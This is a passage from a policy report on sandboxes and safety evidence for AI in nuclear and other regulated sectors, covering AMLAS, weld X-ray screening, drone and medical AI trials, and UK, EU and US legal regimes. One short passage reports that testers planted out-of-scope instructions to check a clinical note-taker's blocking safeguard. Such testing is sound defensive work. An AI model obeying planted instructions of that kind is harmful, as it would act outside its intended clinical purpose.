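In the second stage, engineers turn these requirements into measurable ones. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a car has to identify pedestrians, and its model might be required to draw a box around each person that is no more than 10% too large in any dimension. For welds, "find dangerous defects" might become "find at least 90% of areas of missing fusion longer than 3 mm". Engineers must also specify how well the model should cope with variation, such as a slightly tilted film. Overall accuracy is a poor safety requirement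 because some errors matter more than others. For example, misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 is more dangerous than misreading it as 30.

The third stage concerns data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Completeness is particularly difficult. Hawkins and colleagues consider a system that reads 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight levels of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. Developers of most practical systems cannot cover every combination, so they have to identify the gaps and explain why they are acceptable.

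A model's accuracy depends on the people who label its data. In one study of eye scans that Hawkins and colleagues cite, a model's errors fell by 30% when three specialists resolved their disagreements instead of taking a majority vote. Radiographers could also disagree about whether a faint mark on an X-ray is a defect. A sandbox could help by bringing them together to agree on labelling rules, but they would still have to label the images.

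Developers then build several models and compare them on data not used for training. They log their decisions, choose the best model and pass it on for verification, the fifth stage. Verification uses another set of data, which the developers have not seen and which includes realistic cases meant to make the model fail. If developers knew these cases, they could train the model to handle them without correcting the underlying weakness. In the final stage, engineers install the model on its intended hardware and test it as part of the complete system.

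Difficult cases help find faults, but they do not represent normal work. A licensee that wants to use the formulas for detection and failure rates therefore also needs a representative test set. Combining results from the two sets would produce a figure that describes neither normal nor difficult conditions.

Using AMLAS takes considerable work. It produces 34 pieces of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for the pedestrian-detection AI in an emergency braking system. A sandbox can help most with the first three stages, where specialists decide what the system must do and what data would be suitable. It can help much less with the last three, which require a working model. Even a complete AMLAS case covers only the AI component, so the licensee has to combine it with a case for the whole system.

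### Moving to another site or model

A company that wants to reuse its sandbox results first has to check whether the new use matches the old one in its inputs, equipment, surroundings and the consequences of a mistake. The AI must also have the same role. If people no longer check a model's answers, its accuracy may stay the same, but the site will probably need it to be higher.

The mix of inputs can matter even when nothing else has changed. Suppose a model detects 98% of pores but only 70% of unfused areas in metal parts. If 80% of the defects at one site are pores and the rest are unfused areas, the model finds 92.4% of all defects. At a second site, where the two are equally common, it finds 84%. Both sites have the same kinds of defect and may use identical equipment, but the model meets a 90% target only at the first.

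A short local test may not reveal the difference. Finding all ten defects in a ten-defect test shows only that the detection rate is at least about 74%, at 95% confidence. The licensee can use the earlier results alongside the local ones only if it can show that they came from sufficiently similar conditions.

| Change | What the licensee can reuse | What it has to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, different X-ray machine | Requirements, and most of the hazard analysis | Performance tests on images from the new machine |
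| Same model and equipment, different site | Test methods, and earlier results if the inputs match | Checks on the local mix of defects, staff training and other barriers |
| Same model, fewer human checks | Accuracy results, if the inputs are the same | Hazard analysis, required accuracy and study of how people use the system |
| Retrained model | Requirements, test plan and suitable unseen images | All performance tests |
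| Different supplier's model | Requirements for the task and knowledge of the site | Nearly all evidence about the model, its data and its security |

ONR and Adelard differ on when a change requires complete revalidation, mainly because they consider different kinds of change. ONR writes that not every change requires it, and includes changes around the model, such as a replacement camera. Adelard is describing retraining, and expects any change to the inputs of the training process to require complete revalidation, since even presenting the same data in a different order can significantly affect the result.

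An update therefore sets the count of successful trials back to zero. If developers retrain a system after it has completed 25,000 of its 30,000 trials, they must run all 30,000 on the retrained version. Frequent updates may make it impossible to support a claim about rare failures. The licensee might do better to keep a model with well-known faults, as long as the rest of the system can deal with them.

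### An example: screening welds

Suppose a licensee wants AI to read every weld X-ray. A radiographer will confirm each actionable defect and reread one in 20 of the other images. The licensee claims that, for specified welds and X-ray equipment, this arrangement keeps the risk of a leak ALARP. The table shows part of its case, which uses the findings of the second British project.

| Claim | What came from the sandbox | What the licensee still owes |
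|---|---|---|
| The requirements are sufficiently defined | A target of 90% detection at 95% confidence; advice to balance missed defects against false alarms | The types and sizes of defect that matter; permitted welds and films; a limit on false alarms; a review of the final requirements by weld specialists |
| The system meets the requirements initially | A proposed design with two AI components; the finding that training data are scarce | Tests of both components together for each type of defect; tests on sound welds; an independent method of finding missed defects |
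| The system meets the requirements in the future | Advice to assess planned and unplanned changes and repeat the affected tests | Limits that trigger a new test; regular checks with known defects; a named person who can stop using the system |
| A missed defect will not lead to an unacceptable release | The expectation that other protection will deal with missed defects | Evidence that the other barriers are reliable and independent, with the AI assumed to fail |
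| The arrangement is better than the alternatives | An estimate of cost savings; a suggestion that AI could reduce workers' radiation dose | Measured savings and doses; a comparison with conventional inspection, including a second human reader |

Almost everything in the middle column helps the licensee ask the right question or design the right test. The licensee itself has to produce the evidence in the right-hand column, and some of that evidence may show that the proposal needs to change.

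Take the second claim. The licensee sets a separate 90% target for each type of defect, because the consequences and the difficulty of detection may differ. It argues that the target is met if the complete system passes a suitable test on representative images that the developers have never seen. Suppose the system then produces these results:

| Type of defect | Defects found | Result |
|---|---|---|
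| Pores | 29 of 29 | Pass |
| Wormholes | 45 of 46 | Pass |
| Missing fusion | 27 of 29 | Fail |

The licensee cannot support its claim for missing fusion, even though the system has found 101 of 104 defects overall (97%). A system that detects exactly 90% of missing fusion would do at least as well on those 29 images about 43% of the time.

The licensee could narrow the operating envelope and have a radiographer read every weld made by a process prone to missing fusion. It would lose some time savings but could keep the results for pores and wormholes, provided the remaining welds were similar to those in the test. It could also ask the developers to retrain the model with more examples of missing fusion. That might correct the weakness, but the licensee would then have to test the new model on all three types of defect again.

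## Supervised trials in aviation, medicine and industrial safety

Tests on stored images leave out many everyday conditions, such as dirty cameras and tired staff. Where a failure would do limited harm, a regulator can let companies try the technology under supervision and collect evidence from daily use. The CAA, the aviation regulator that advised the organisers of the first nuclear pilot, does this with drones. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has a programme for medical AI, and HSE has run one for safety technology in construction.

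### Drones in shared airspace

Pilots avoid collisions partly by looking out of the window, but a small drone is very hard to see. The CAA's *Airspace Policy Concept* (2023) added that drones could not yet detect and avoid other aircraft as well as a pilot can. The regulator therefore restricted drones flying beyond their operator's sight to airspace closed to other aircraft. These closures last at most 90 days, according to FlightGlobal, so a company cannot rely on them to run a delivery business. Flying a drone alone also provides little evidence of how it would operate around other aircraft.

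The sandbox uses an intermediate arrangement called a temporary reserved area. An air traffic service manages the area and sets conditions for other aircraft to enter. It might admit only aircraft that broadcast their position, or require pilots to agree their entry beforehand. It can also exclude all other aircraft.

In December 2023, the CAA offered six places, in three rounds of two, on terms set out in its *Regulatory Sandbox for the development of capabilities to integrate Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2023). Applicants needed an agreement with an air traffic service, experience of applying for permission to fly beyond the pilot's sight, and a drone that was ready to fly. They also had to write their safety case without the CAA's help. The CAA excluded purely commercial flights that would teach it little, and any flight that did not need a reserved area. It gave advice for free, and the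 companies paid all other costs.

These conditions are much stricter than those for a nuclear workshop. A place in the drone sandbox does not include permission to fly. The company needs separate approvals for the airspace change and the flights, and under the CAA's *Temporary or Trial ACP for BVLOS* (2024), the airspace approval depends on the flight approval. Regulatory teams outside the sandbox make these decisions.

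Several parties can stop a flight or a trial. The remote pilot must always be able to intervene and change the drone's course, and the air traffic service controls who enters the area. The CAA can also suspend an operator's authorisation under ordinary drone law.

By March 2026, the sandbox had produced data from 1,097 flights totalling more than 200 hours, according to the CAA's *Test & Evaluation Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026). The projects came from Amazon, Wing, Matternet, the National Police Air Service, the inspection company Airspection and the Snowdonia Aerospace Centre. The data covered radar, radio links and the accuracy of the positions that drones broadcast. Over a month of one operator's flights, the broadcast position differed from the drone's own reading by an average of 10.34 metres horizontally and about 6 feet vertically. These averages could include occasional large errors,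 which are the most likely to contribute to a collision.

The CAA also collects data from 11 operators who fly close to structures such as railways and wind turbines, where crewed aircraft are uncommon. It records an incident when a drone leaves its permitted flight volume or a crewed aircraft enters it. It also records leading indicators, which are earlier warnings such as a drone straying from its planned route while still inside the volume. In just over 450 flights, the CAA recorded nine leading indicators and no incidents. Eight of the nine were other aircraft passing through the surrounding airspace, which is not necessarily dangerous.

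A run of 450 flights without an incident shows only that the incident rate is below about one in 150 flights, at 95% confidence (by the 3/*n* rule). That rate would be poor for an airline, but an incident here is still several steps short of a collision, and the CAA can learn from the warnings before an incident occurs.

In October 2025, the CAA let the police move their trials into shared airspace after reviewing a detailed safety case (Jacques, 2025, *CAA unlocks next stage in police uncrewed aircraft trials*). The police could then fly by day for the first time, alongside suitably equipped private aircraft. The CAA also approved and then extended a trial in which drones carry blood samples across central London, according to the Regulatory Innovation Office (2025), a government body that helps regulators remove barriers to new technology. The government wants drone flights beyond the remote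 pilot's sight to be routine by 2027.

The flight data led to at least one change in guidance. In November 2025, the CAA used results from flights near structures to add advice on railways, wind farms and the definition of flight volumes. A separate policy lets the CAA assess the risks of a test site once, so that each operator does not have to repeat the work. Within four months, the CAA revised this policy to allow tests in which drones drop objects, but it did so at the request of companies rather than because of flight data.

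These trials have not tested AI as such. In February 2026, the chair of the UK Civil Aviation Authority told ministers in *Enabling Safe AI-Driven Innovation in UK Aviation* that the regulator had "laid strong foundations" for adopting AI, but the regulator does not appear to have announced a live AI trial.

### Medical AI running in the background

MHRA's sandbox, the AI Airlock, covers only AI. The pilot ran from 2024 to 2025 and attracted about 40 applications, according to the *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025). MHRA chose five companies; one became insolvent and the other four finished. For the second phase, it chose seven products from 51 applications, according to the *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026).

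To enter the pilot, a developer had to be working on an AI medical device and have the right to sell it in the UK. The MHRA then looked for a likely benefit to patients, a new idea, an unresolved regulatory question and a proposal that was ready to test. Companies paid for their own tests and found their own data.

The Airlock combines three kinds of test. A "simulation" is a workshop, much like a nuclear advisory sandbox, and four of the seven products in the second phase had only a simulation. The other three also went through "virtual" tests on a computer and "real-world" tests. In real-world tests, the AI runs in the setting where clinicians would use it, but nobody uses the output under test to make a decision about a patient. In the second phase, MHRA defined these tests as using past or synthetic data. Stopping one would therefore not disrupt anyone's care. Project teams could take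 any concerns to a governance board.

The most detailed results come from TORTUS, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical notes. Clinicians already use it, and the trial examined two extra safeguards. The first, the Shell, looks for statements in the notes that the conversation does not support and removes or corrects them. In late 2025, the company ran the Shell in the background on more than 130,000 consultations without changing the notes clinicians received, according to TORTUS's *MHRA AI Airlock Phase 2 Report*.

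The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) includes the company's comparison of the virtual and real-world tests. "Drift" here means unsupported text that could influence a diagnosis, prescription or other clinical decision.

| | Virtual test | Real consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Passages with drift, without the Shell | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Passages with drift, with the Shell | 0.3% | 1.3% |
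| Reduction in drift | 86% | 55% |
| All unsupported passages, with the Shell | 0.2% | 1.1% |

The Shell helped in both settings, and MHRA described it as consistently effective, but it left more than five times as many unsupported passages in real consultations as in the virtual test. Because each note contains many passages, even a small error rate per passage can affect a large share of notes. MHRA reported possible drift in about 39% of real notes without the safeguards and 20% with them, which matches the rates in the table if a typical note has about 17 passages and the errors are independent.

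The second safeguard blocks instructions that ask the software to do something outside its intended purpose, such as suggest a diagnosis. It worked well in the virtual test, where testers planted many such instructions, but made no significant difference in real use because clinicians rarely typed them. A safeguard that does well in a difficult test can therefore do little to reduce everyday errors.

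The MHRA helped design the tests, but the companies ran them and analysed the results. That is reasonable for exploring a regulatory question, though a regulator would want more independence before relying on the figures for approval.

Several other findings bear on the nuclear proposals:

- **People stop checking.** In the pilot, a monitoring system followed 180 reports at two hospitals and found that staff at one of them relied too heavily on the AI. Fatigue, distraction and time pressure contributed. This is a small sample, but it supports the nuclear groups' concern about radiographers. Participants in the second phase suggested tracking how long people spend on each review and how much they edit.
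- **The human benchmark may be wrong.** Octopath, which examines tissue images for signs of cancer, detected 32% more dividing cells than pathologists did, and chemical staining supported a high proportion of its findings. A test that treated the pathologists as correct would have counted the extra cells as false alarms.
- **A perfect score can still hide errors.** A system that answers questions from official clinical guidelines invented nothing in 436 answers, while a basic model did so 23 times. By the 3/*n* rule, the better system could still invent something in about 70 of every 10,000 answers. MHRA accepted that such errors may be too rare to appear before a product goes on sale, and recommended stronger monitoring afterwards.

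Selection for the Airlock is not regulatory approval, as Healthcare Management's *MHRA trials five AI technologies* noted. The second phase produced 31 recommendations, many for new guidance. While MHRA was writing its report, draft regulations appeared that would let some developers agree planned updates in advance, as participants had wanted. MHRA was already reforming the law, so it is hard to tell how much the sandbox contributed to the draft regulations.

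### Safety technology on construction sites

HSE's sandbox began in April 2023 with six start-ups and seven large construction and infrastructure companies, including Balfour Beatty and Heathrow Airport, according to KHL's *Six startups selected for first regulatory sandbox for industrial safetytech*. HSE ran it through its Discovering Safety programme with Safetytech Accelerator, a non-profit that had invited technology companies to apply. The start-ups worked on AI, robotics and other ways to manage risk, and HSE wanted to understand why companies were slow to adopt these technologies.

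HSE does not generally approve such equipment before companies use it, so the start-ups could not expect approval at the end of the project. The construction companies were the dutyholders on their own sites and could stop using a device that caused trouble. HSE announced the end of the project in *Sharing knowledge and new technologies*. The main result was information about the technology and the barriers to using it. KHL's *Sandbox aims to shape future of smarter health and safety* reported that five technology companies took part in a six-month successor, the Smarter Regulation Sandbox. They worked on products that use regulatory information to help construction firms comply with the law.

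Safety technology is fairly easy to try out because a site can add it to its existing precautions. Suppose a camera warns a digger driver that somebody is behind the machine. If the camera fails, the site still has its barriers, mirrors and trained staff. The trial becomes riskier if the driver relies on the camera and looks in the mirrors less often.

### Controls on a live trial

Most supervised trials depend on some combination of six controls, each with its own weakness.

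| Control | How it limits harm | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted place and numbers | A failure can affect only a few people | The trial leaves out conditions that are common elsewhere |
| Running alongside the existing method | Staff keep acting on the method they trust | Nobody learns how staff behave once they depend on the new one |
| Human override | A person can take control | The person notices the problem too late |
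| Stop conditions | The trial ends when results cross an agreed limit | The limit is too loose, or covers the wrong measurement |
| Incident reporting | Near misses reveal a weakness before an accident | People report only what they notice |
| Staged expansion | Results from one stage inform the next | Earlier results do not apply to the new conditions |

The participants need to agree the stop conditions in advance, because a team that has worked on a trial for months will be tempted to explain away bad results. For example, under NHS England's plan for its AI summaries of patients' hospital stays, staff would monitor measures such as the rate of invented statements, and a planned update could not go ahead unless it met set limits on those measures.

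A lower limit on warnings detects a rise in the warning rate sooner but causes more unnecessary pauses. The drone flights near structures produced about one warning in every 50 flights. Suppose an operator reviews its flights in blocks of 50 and pauses after any block with three or more warnings. If the underlying rate hasn't changed, chance alone will cause a pause after about 8% of blocks. If the rate rises fourfold, the operator will pause after the first block about 76% of the time. Pausing after two or more warnings would raise that to 91%, but would also cause a pause after 26% of blocks when the rate hasn't changed.

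Staged expansion depends on recognising what counts as a new stage. The police drones clearly entered one when they began to share airspace. A new stage is less obvious when a hospital keeps the same AI model but stops asking a clinician to confirm each result. DeepX, which makes software for assessing skin lesions, explored gradually reducing clinician confirmation in the Airlock. MHRA concluded that such a change could alter the device's risk and even its legal class, although the software stayed the same.

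### Why reactor safety functions are different

A drone company can test the navigation system it will use in cities by first flying one light aircraft over open country, where a crash would do far less damage. The worst reactor accidents have no equivalent small version. A new reactor starts up in stages, at low power and with little radioactive material built up in its fuel, so engineers can test much of the equipment before the hazard reaches its full size. But they cannot let a reactor that has run for years lose its cooling to see whether an AI system responds correctly.

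Nuclear plants are also few and seldom need their protective systems, whereas TORTUS had more than 130,000 consultations to learn from in four months. If ten reactors each call on a protective system once a year, they would need 300 years to accumulate the 3,000 failure-free demands that support a failure probability of one in 1,000.

Medicine has a milder version of this problem with rare diseases. Eye2Gene helps identify rare inherited eye conditions. Outcomes can take a long time to appear, and genetic tests are often inconclusive. Participants in the Airlock found it difficult to define reliable warning signs for such a product. A reactor operator would usually know whether a protective system had worked, but would have even fewer cases.

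The usual controls also offer less protection. Limiting a trial to one reactor does not limit how much radioactive material that reactor could release. Incident reporting is still useful, but engineers would need to know how each near miss relates to a serious accident before they could use the reports to estimate the risk.

Regulators outside the nuclear industry also use discussion when a live trial would be difficult. The CAA took part in a sandbox on spacecraft that approach and service other satellites. According to the Regulatory Innovation Office, companies and regulators examined the licensing process and looked for gaps in the law. This approach is much closer to ONR's than to the drone flights.

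### Where nuclear sites can use trials

A test rig with no radioactive material gives engineers the most freedom. They could build a copy of a robotic glovebox, fill it with a harmless substitute and make the arm fail repeatedly. At 100 trials a day, they would complete 3,000 in a month. They could also let the arm hit the wall, which nobody would try in a working glovebox. However, the rig would test only the faults engineers thought to create, and it would not show how radiation affects the cameras over several years.

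Sites can also try AI in jobs that do not affect safety, such as finding old documents or planning office maintenance. These trials can show how staff use the software, how often suppliers change it and whether the site's records are good enough. But the licensee must first check that the job is separate from safety. A document search tool does not qualify if engineers use it to find the operating limits for a pump.

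Running the AI in shadow is probably the most useful method to borrow from medicine. A radiographer would read each weld image and record a decision as usual. The AI would read the same image, but nobody at the plant would see its answer until later. The site would collect evidence from its own equipment and welds without depending on the AI, and could gather enough defects to test a 90% detection target. The site would still need an independent check for missed defects, and a separate trial to learn how radiographers behave when they can see the AI's answer.

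Shadow running works less well for AI that controls equipment. If the AI would open a valve but the operator leaves it shut, the temperature and pressure from then on depend on the operator's choice, so nobody finds out what the AI's choice would have led to. Engineers can compare the two decisions, but to test a sequence of decisions they need a simulator and evidence that it behaves like the real plant.

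## Laws that suspend or soften rules for a trial

Most of the trials in aviation, medicine and construction took place within existing law. When a rule forbids what a company wants to test, governments have several legal ways to allow the trial. These differ in who decides, which duties still apply, who is liable for harm and how the arrangement ends.

### Five legal devices

Suppose the law requires a registered professional to sign every X-ray report, and a hospital wants an AI system to report some X-rays by itself.

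**Guidance without relief** is the mildest device. The regulator explains how it interprets the rule and what kinds of arrangement would comply with it. Duties and liability don't change, and the help ends with the project. Nuclear sandboxes work this way. Guidance is useful when a participant, such as a hospital, is unsure what the rule means, but not when the rule clearly prohibits what it wants to do.

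Under **discretion not to enforce**, the rule stays in place but the regulator promises not to act on a breach. The promise binds only the regulator that makes it. In its letters to financial firms, the FCA promised not to take disciplinary action during the test, but customers could still claim compensation. The regulator can withdraw the promise if the firm breaks its conditions.

**An individual exemption** makes the hospital's conduct lawful. A regulator can grant one only if legislation already gives it the power, and that legislation usually sets a test for using it. For example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may exempt a company from one of its reactor rules if special circumstances justify it and the exemption poses no undue risk to public health and safety. The hospital's other duties continue. A patient could still sue for negligence, but could not rely on a breach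 of the exempted rule. The exemption ends when it expires or the regulator revokes it.

**Temporary disapplication of legislation** is used when nobody has the power to grant an exemption. Parliament, or a minister using powers granted by Parliament, suspends the rule for approved trials. The legislation that suspends it determines which duties and claims still apply. When the suspension ends, the hospital must follow the old rule again unless the government has permanently changed it.

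**An alternative authorising body** makes the decision in place of the usual regulator. It may be just as strict, but it follows its own procedures and judges the evidence itself. Liability can also shift if the new body agrees to cover claims against the company. The arrangement lasts until the project closes or the company applies to the usual regulator.

The stronger devices suit prescriptive rules better than goal-setting ones. An AI system might report scans as safely as a radiologist, so suspending the rule that requires a radiologist's signature need not increase the risk. But if a minister suspended the ALARP duty, a company could leave out a precaution that was well worth its cost, and the suspension would do nothing except permit that extra risk.

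### The AI Growth Lab

British ministers want a general power to disapply legislation for trials, and they already have a narrower one for financial markets. The Treasury sets up each financial market sandbox by statutory instrument, which is secondary legislation that ministers make under an Act. In the debate in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 13*, the minister said Parliament would have to approve any change to an Act, while lesser changes would receive lighter scrutiny.

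The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) proposed a similar scheme for the whole economy in *AI Growth Lab* (October 2025). An Act would list the regulations that ministers could modify and the "red lines" that they could never change. Ministers would then create a sandbox for a particular subject, such as AI agents in professional services, and each company would receive a licence with its own limits and monitoring.

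The Lab could end a pilot at any time, and regulators would enforce all unmodified rules as usual. Consumers would keep their rights to redress under consumer law, contract and tort (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence), but claims could still be hard to bring. If an AI system misreads a scan that no radiologist has checked, the patient may have to work out whether the hospital, the developer or both were at fault. The consumer group Which? supported a cross-economy sandbox, but its *DSIT consultation on proposed AI Growth Lab* warned that redress across several sectors could become too complex for consumers.

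DSIT offered two ways to run the Lab. The government could operate it centrally, with regulators on an oversight committee, or a lead regulator could run each sandbox. DSIT expected the central version to be better at anticipating new uses of AI, and the regulator-led version to suit highly regulated sectors that need specialist knowledge. On that reasoning, ONR would lead any sandbox on a nuclear site.

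The proposal's medical example shows how hard it is to draw a red line around safety. DSIT intended the red lines to include "safety provisions", yet it also suggested piloting changes to the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations, which protect patients from unnecessary radiation. Under these regulations, identifiable registered professionals are legally responsible for each exposure and for interpreting the image, so an AI system may assist but cannot do the job alone.

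DSIT could reasonably reply that the trial would change who does the work but leave the protection intact. The red line would then protect an outcome rather than a piece of legislation. Someone would have to judge before the trial whether patients would be as safe without the rule, which is much of what the trial is meant to find out.

### The Regulating for Growth Bill

The plan became part of a wider bill, the Regulating for Growth Bill, which the government announced in the King's Speech of May 2026. According to the UK government's *The King's Speech 2026 background briefing notes* (2026), the bill would let ministers temporarily relax existing rules, "under strict controls", for real-world trials. It would also strengthen the duty of regulators such as HSE and the Environment Agency to consider economic growth. The government promised that this would not undermine their core work on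 safety and the environment.

The UK government's *Regulation Action Plan progress report* (2026) still called the bill "upcoming" that summer. The powers did not yet exist in September, when the Chancellor promised to have them ready for use in 2027. HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026) lists delivery robots, medical treatments, defence technology and autonomous ships as possible uses. None of the government's examples involves a nuclear site, although DSIT had asked whether sandboxes could also help clean energy.

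The UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), a guide for businesses, gives the likely order of events. Someone identifies a law that blocks an innovation, and the government legislates for a sandbox. Companies then apply, agree the scope and safeguards, and begin testing. Parliament would therefore consider relaxing the law before anyone had settled which companies would take part or how each would control its risks. Much of the protection would depend on the licences.

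After a successful trial, the government could make the change permanent through further legislation. This avoids a sudden return to the old rule, but it also gives ministers considerable power. In *The Regulating For Growth Bill*, Carr (2026), who previously developed a proposed Regulators Bill, calls it potentially "the mother of all Henry VIII powers", meaning powers that let ministers change Acts of Parliament through secondary legislation. Carr welcomes it because Parliament has too little time to update every outdated Act. But a House of Lords committee repeatedly criticised an earlier product safety bill for giving ministers overly broad powers, and the government ended up with narrower ones.

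Making a rule change permanent also requires stronger evidence than the trial did. Suppose an AI system reads 3,000 scans without a serious mistake. By the 3/*n* rule, its rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as one in 1,000. If hospitals then used it for a million scans a year, it could make 1,000 serious mistakes annually. A general change in the law would also benefit companies whose systems nobody had tested, and it might not require the close supervision that made the trial safe.

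### Would safety law be off limits?

Ministers have described the protection of safety law in several ways. Narayan's parliamentary answer *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) listed "consumer safety provisions" and workers' protections among the rules "strictly out of scope". That is narrower than DSIT's "safety provisions", because a rule protecting people living near an industrial site may not count as a consumer rule.

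In March 2026, a member of the House of Lords asked the minister to confirm that safety obligations would be among the red lines. In a reply reproduced in Westminster Brief's *AI Growth Lab*, the minister promised "robust safeguards to protect fundamental rights and safety" but did not confirm this. In the King's Speech notes, the government promised protections for consumers, workers and human rights, and the July guide referred only to "maintaining standards and protections". A red line would prevent ministers from relaxing a safety rule at all, but they could still relax one subject to safeguards. The bill will have to specify which applies to safety obligations.

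Safety professionals have objected to the lack of detail. The Institution of Occupational Safety and Health (IOSH) considers it unacceptable to expose employees to experimental technology without full transparency, meaningful consultation and robust safeguards (Boocock, 2026, *IOSH statement on King's Speech*). Workers are in a weaker position than the FCA's volunteer customers, because refusing to take part could mean refusing to do their jobs.

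The Trades Union Congress (TUC) had already declined to join a government taskforce on health and safety regulation. In a letter in *Evidence to the Industry and Regulators Committee*, Dykes (2026) explained that the TUC did not think the taskforce could credibly improve protection while pursuing a 25% cut in regulatory burdens. The letter was about that wider programme, not the sandbox powers, but it suggests how unions may react to those powers.

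Other critics want the public involved earlier. Responsible AI UK, an academic network, told DSIT that the proposal did not meaningfully involve the people it would affect. It wanted a complete ban on changing laws that protect human rights, equality, workers and consumer safety. Companies can also lobby over which rules to suspend. Warnes (2026), in *How Silicon Valley lobbied to put delivery robots on UK pavements*, reported that ministers had let British streets become a "test ground" amid lobbying by the robot company Starship Technologies.

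A Lords committee found that delays, overlapping requirements and unclear duties could deter investment, and called for a regulatory reform bill, according to MLex's *UK regulators lack clarity on growth mandate* (2026). Industry groups welcomed the sandbox powers but told ministers that businesses still lacked clarity, according to Figueiredo's *UK legislative plan keeps AI focus on growth* (2026). Bernhard Maier, a lawyer quoted in City AM's *Can Britain's AI growth lab speed up innovation without risking safety?*, thought sandboxing made perfect sense in some contexts but could be "inappropriate or dangerous" in others.

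### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union offers milder relief. Article 57 of its AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox, alone or jointly with others. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, but amendments agreed that year moved it to 2 August 2027.

A developer and the national authority agree on a plan to build and test a system for a limited time before it goes on the market. The plan may include supervised tests in real conditions. At the end, the authority writes an exit report, which the developer can use as evidence of compliance. Other authorities must take the report into account favourably, but the report is not an approval.

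The Act's requirements continue to apply throughout, but authorities may not fine a developer for breaching the Act if it keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. The same protection covers other laws only where the authorities responsible for them took an active part and gave guidance. Advice from an AI authority alone would therefore not protect a nuclear operator from a fine by its nuclear regulator.

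Developers remain liable for any damage that their experiments cause to third parties. The authority can also suspend the testing, temporarily or permanently, if it finds a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and no effective way to reduce it. A developer who follows bad official advice in good faith may therefore avoid a fine but still have to stop the test and compensate the victims.

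Under Article 58, small companies can normally take part free of charge. Article 59 allows developers working on certain public interests, including the safety of critical infrastructure, to reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose. They must keep the data isolated, may not use them for decisions about the people concerned, and must delete them afterwards.

Articles 60 and 61 of the EU AI Act allow real-world tests of some high-risk systems outside a sandbox. The developer needs an approved plan, and a test can normally last up to six months, with one extension of the same length. Participants must generally give informed consent and may withdraw. People must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's outputs, which is easy when the system recommends a place to inspect but much harder when it has already moved a robot arm.

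### Waivers in the United States

American proposals go further in relaxing rules. Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. It would let a company ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to waive or modify a federal regulation that hindered its AI product. The company would have to describe the risks and how it would control them, and the agency responsible for the regulation would review the request. A waiver would last two years, and renewals could extend it to ten, which is long enough for a company to build a whole business on an exemption from a rule that formally still exists. The bill does not appear to have passed either chamber of Congress.

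Two states already have schemes that relax their own laws for trials. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signs individual agreements that can reduce penalties, allow time to correct a breach or relax particular requirements. Under one agreement, Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system worked alone. If all 250 were correct, the 3/*n* rule would support a claim that the error rate for that class is no more than about one in 83.

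Texas lets approved companies test AI for up to 36 months without some of the licences or authorisations that state law would otherwise require. The state's attorney general cannot punish them for breaching a waived requirement. The state cannot waive the core prohibitions in its AI law, such as the ban on developing AI to encourage self-harm or crime. States cannot suspend federal law, including nuclear safety regulation.

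### Test reactors outside ordinary licensing

The most ambitious nuclear example is a US pilot programme for test reactors, which does not involve AI. A company normally needs a licence from the NRC to run a commercial reactor in the United States. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to set up the pilot programme outside its national laboratories. The goal was for at least three reactors to reach criticality, a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, by 4 July 2026.

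The department authorises these test reactors itself, without an NRC licence. Companies still have to submit a safety analysis, which the department assesses under its own orders. The companies pay to design, build, operate and dismantle the reactors. Federal law allows the department to indemnify its contractors for nuclear accidents, which can move part of the financial risk to taxpayers. A company that later wants to run a commercial plant has to apply to the NRC for a licence.

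That later review may be narrower than usual. A second presidential order told the NRC to create a faster route for designs that the department had tested and found safe, and to focus on risks from the new use. This avoids repeating work if the test conditions match commercial service, but if they do not, the NRC may have too little room to question the original evidence. ONR, by contrast, has reserved future decisions on AI for a team independent of its sandbox.

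Within three months of the order, the department had selected 11 projects from ten companies. In November 2025, one of those companies, Valar Atomics, achieved criticality in an experiment with Los Alamos National Laboratory at a government facility. The experiment did not use the company's own pilot reactor.

Reaching criticality by a certain date is a poor measure of success because a reactor can be critical while producing almost no heat. Criticality confirms the physics of the core but provides little evidence about cooling or wear. For example, *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) describes how the operators of Fermi 1, a reactor near Detroit with an experimental design, tested it at low power for several years. After it reached full power, a problem with the circulation of its sodium coolant caused two fuel assemblies to melt. No radiation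 escaped.

Critics object to the pilot programme's secrecy and to the department's role. NPR reported in January 2026 that the department had rewritten its internal safety orders, cutting hundreds of pages, and had shared the new versions with companies before the public saw them. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a long-standing critic of the industry, argued that such changes were dismantling the oversight that had prevented another serious accident.

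The department is also responsible for promoting nuclear power. Until 1974, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated it. The commission granted a construction permit for the Fermi 1 reactor even though its own advisory committee had found too little information to conclude that the reactor could operate safely. Congress later gave promotion to a predecessor of the Energy Department and safety to the NRC. The pilot again gives some safety decisions to an agency that promotes nuclear power.

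The case for the programme is that a developer needs a working reactor to produce operating data, and the department has long overseen research reactors. Longstreth and colleagues accept that the NRC should become faster, but they recommend narrow adjustments, warning that sweeping reform could slow the agency down and damage public confidence.

Like a live-trial sandbox, the pilot lets a limited group of companies test new technology under official supervision, and the results may inform later approval. But it has a production target, and the regulator that will license commercial versions does not supervise the tests, so it is closer to a separate licensing route for research reactors.

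### What each regime relaxes

| Regime | What it relaxes | What it does not relax |
|---|---|---|
| British nuclear sandboxes | Nothing | All safety, security and environmental law |
| AI Growth Lab and Regulating for Growth Bill (planned) | Legislation that ministers modify or disapply for approved trials | Under DSIT's proposal, red lines and consumers' rights to redress; the final list is unsettled |
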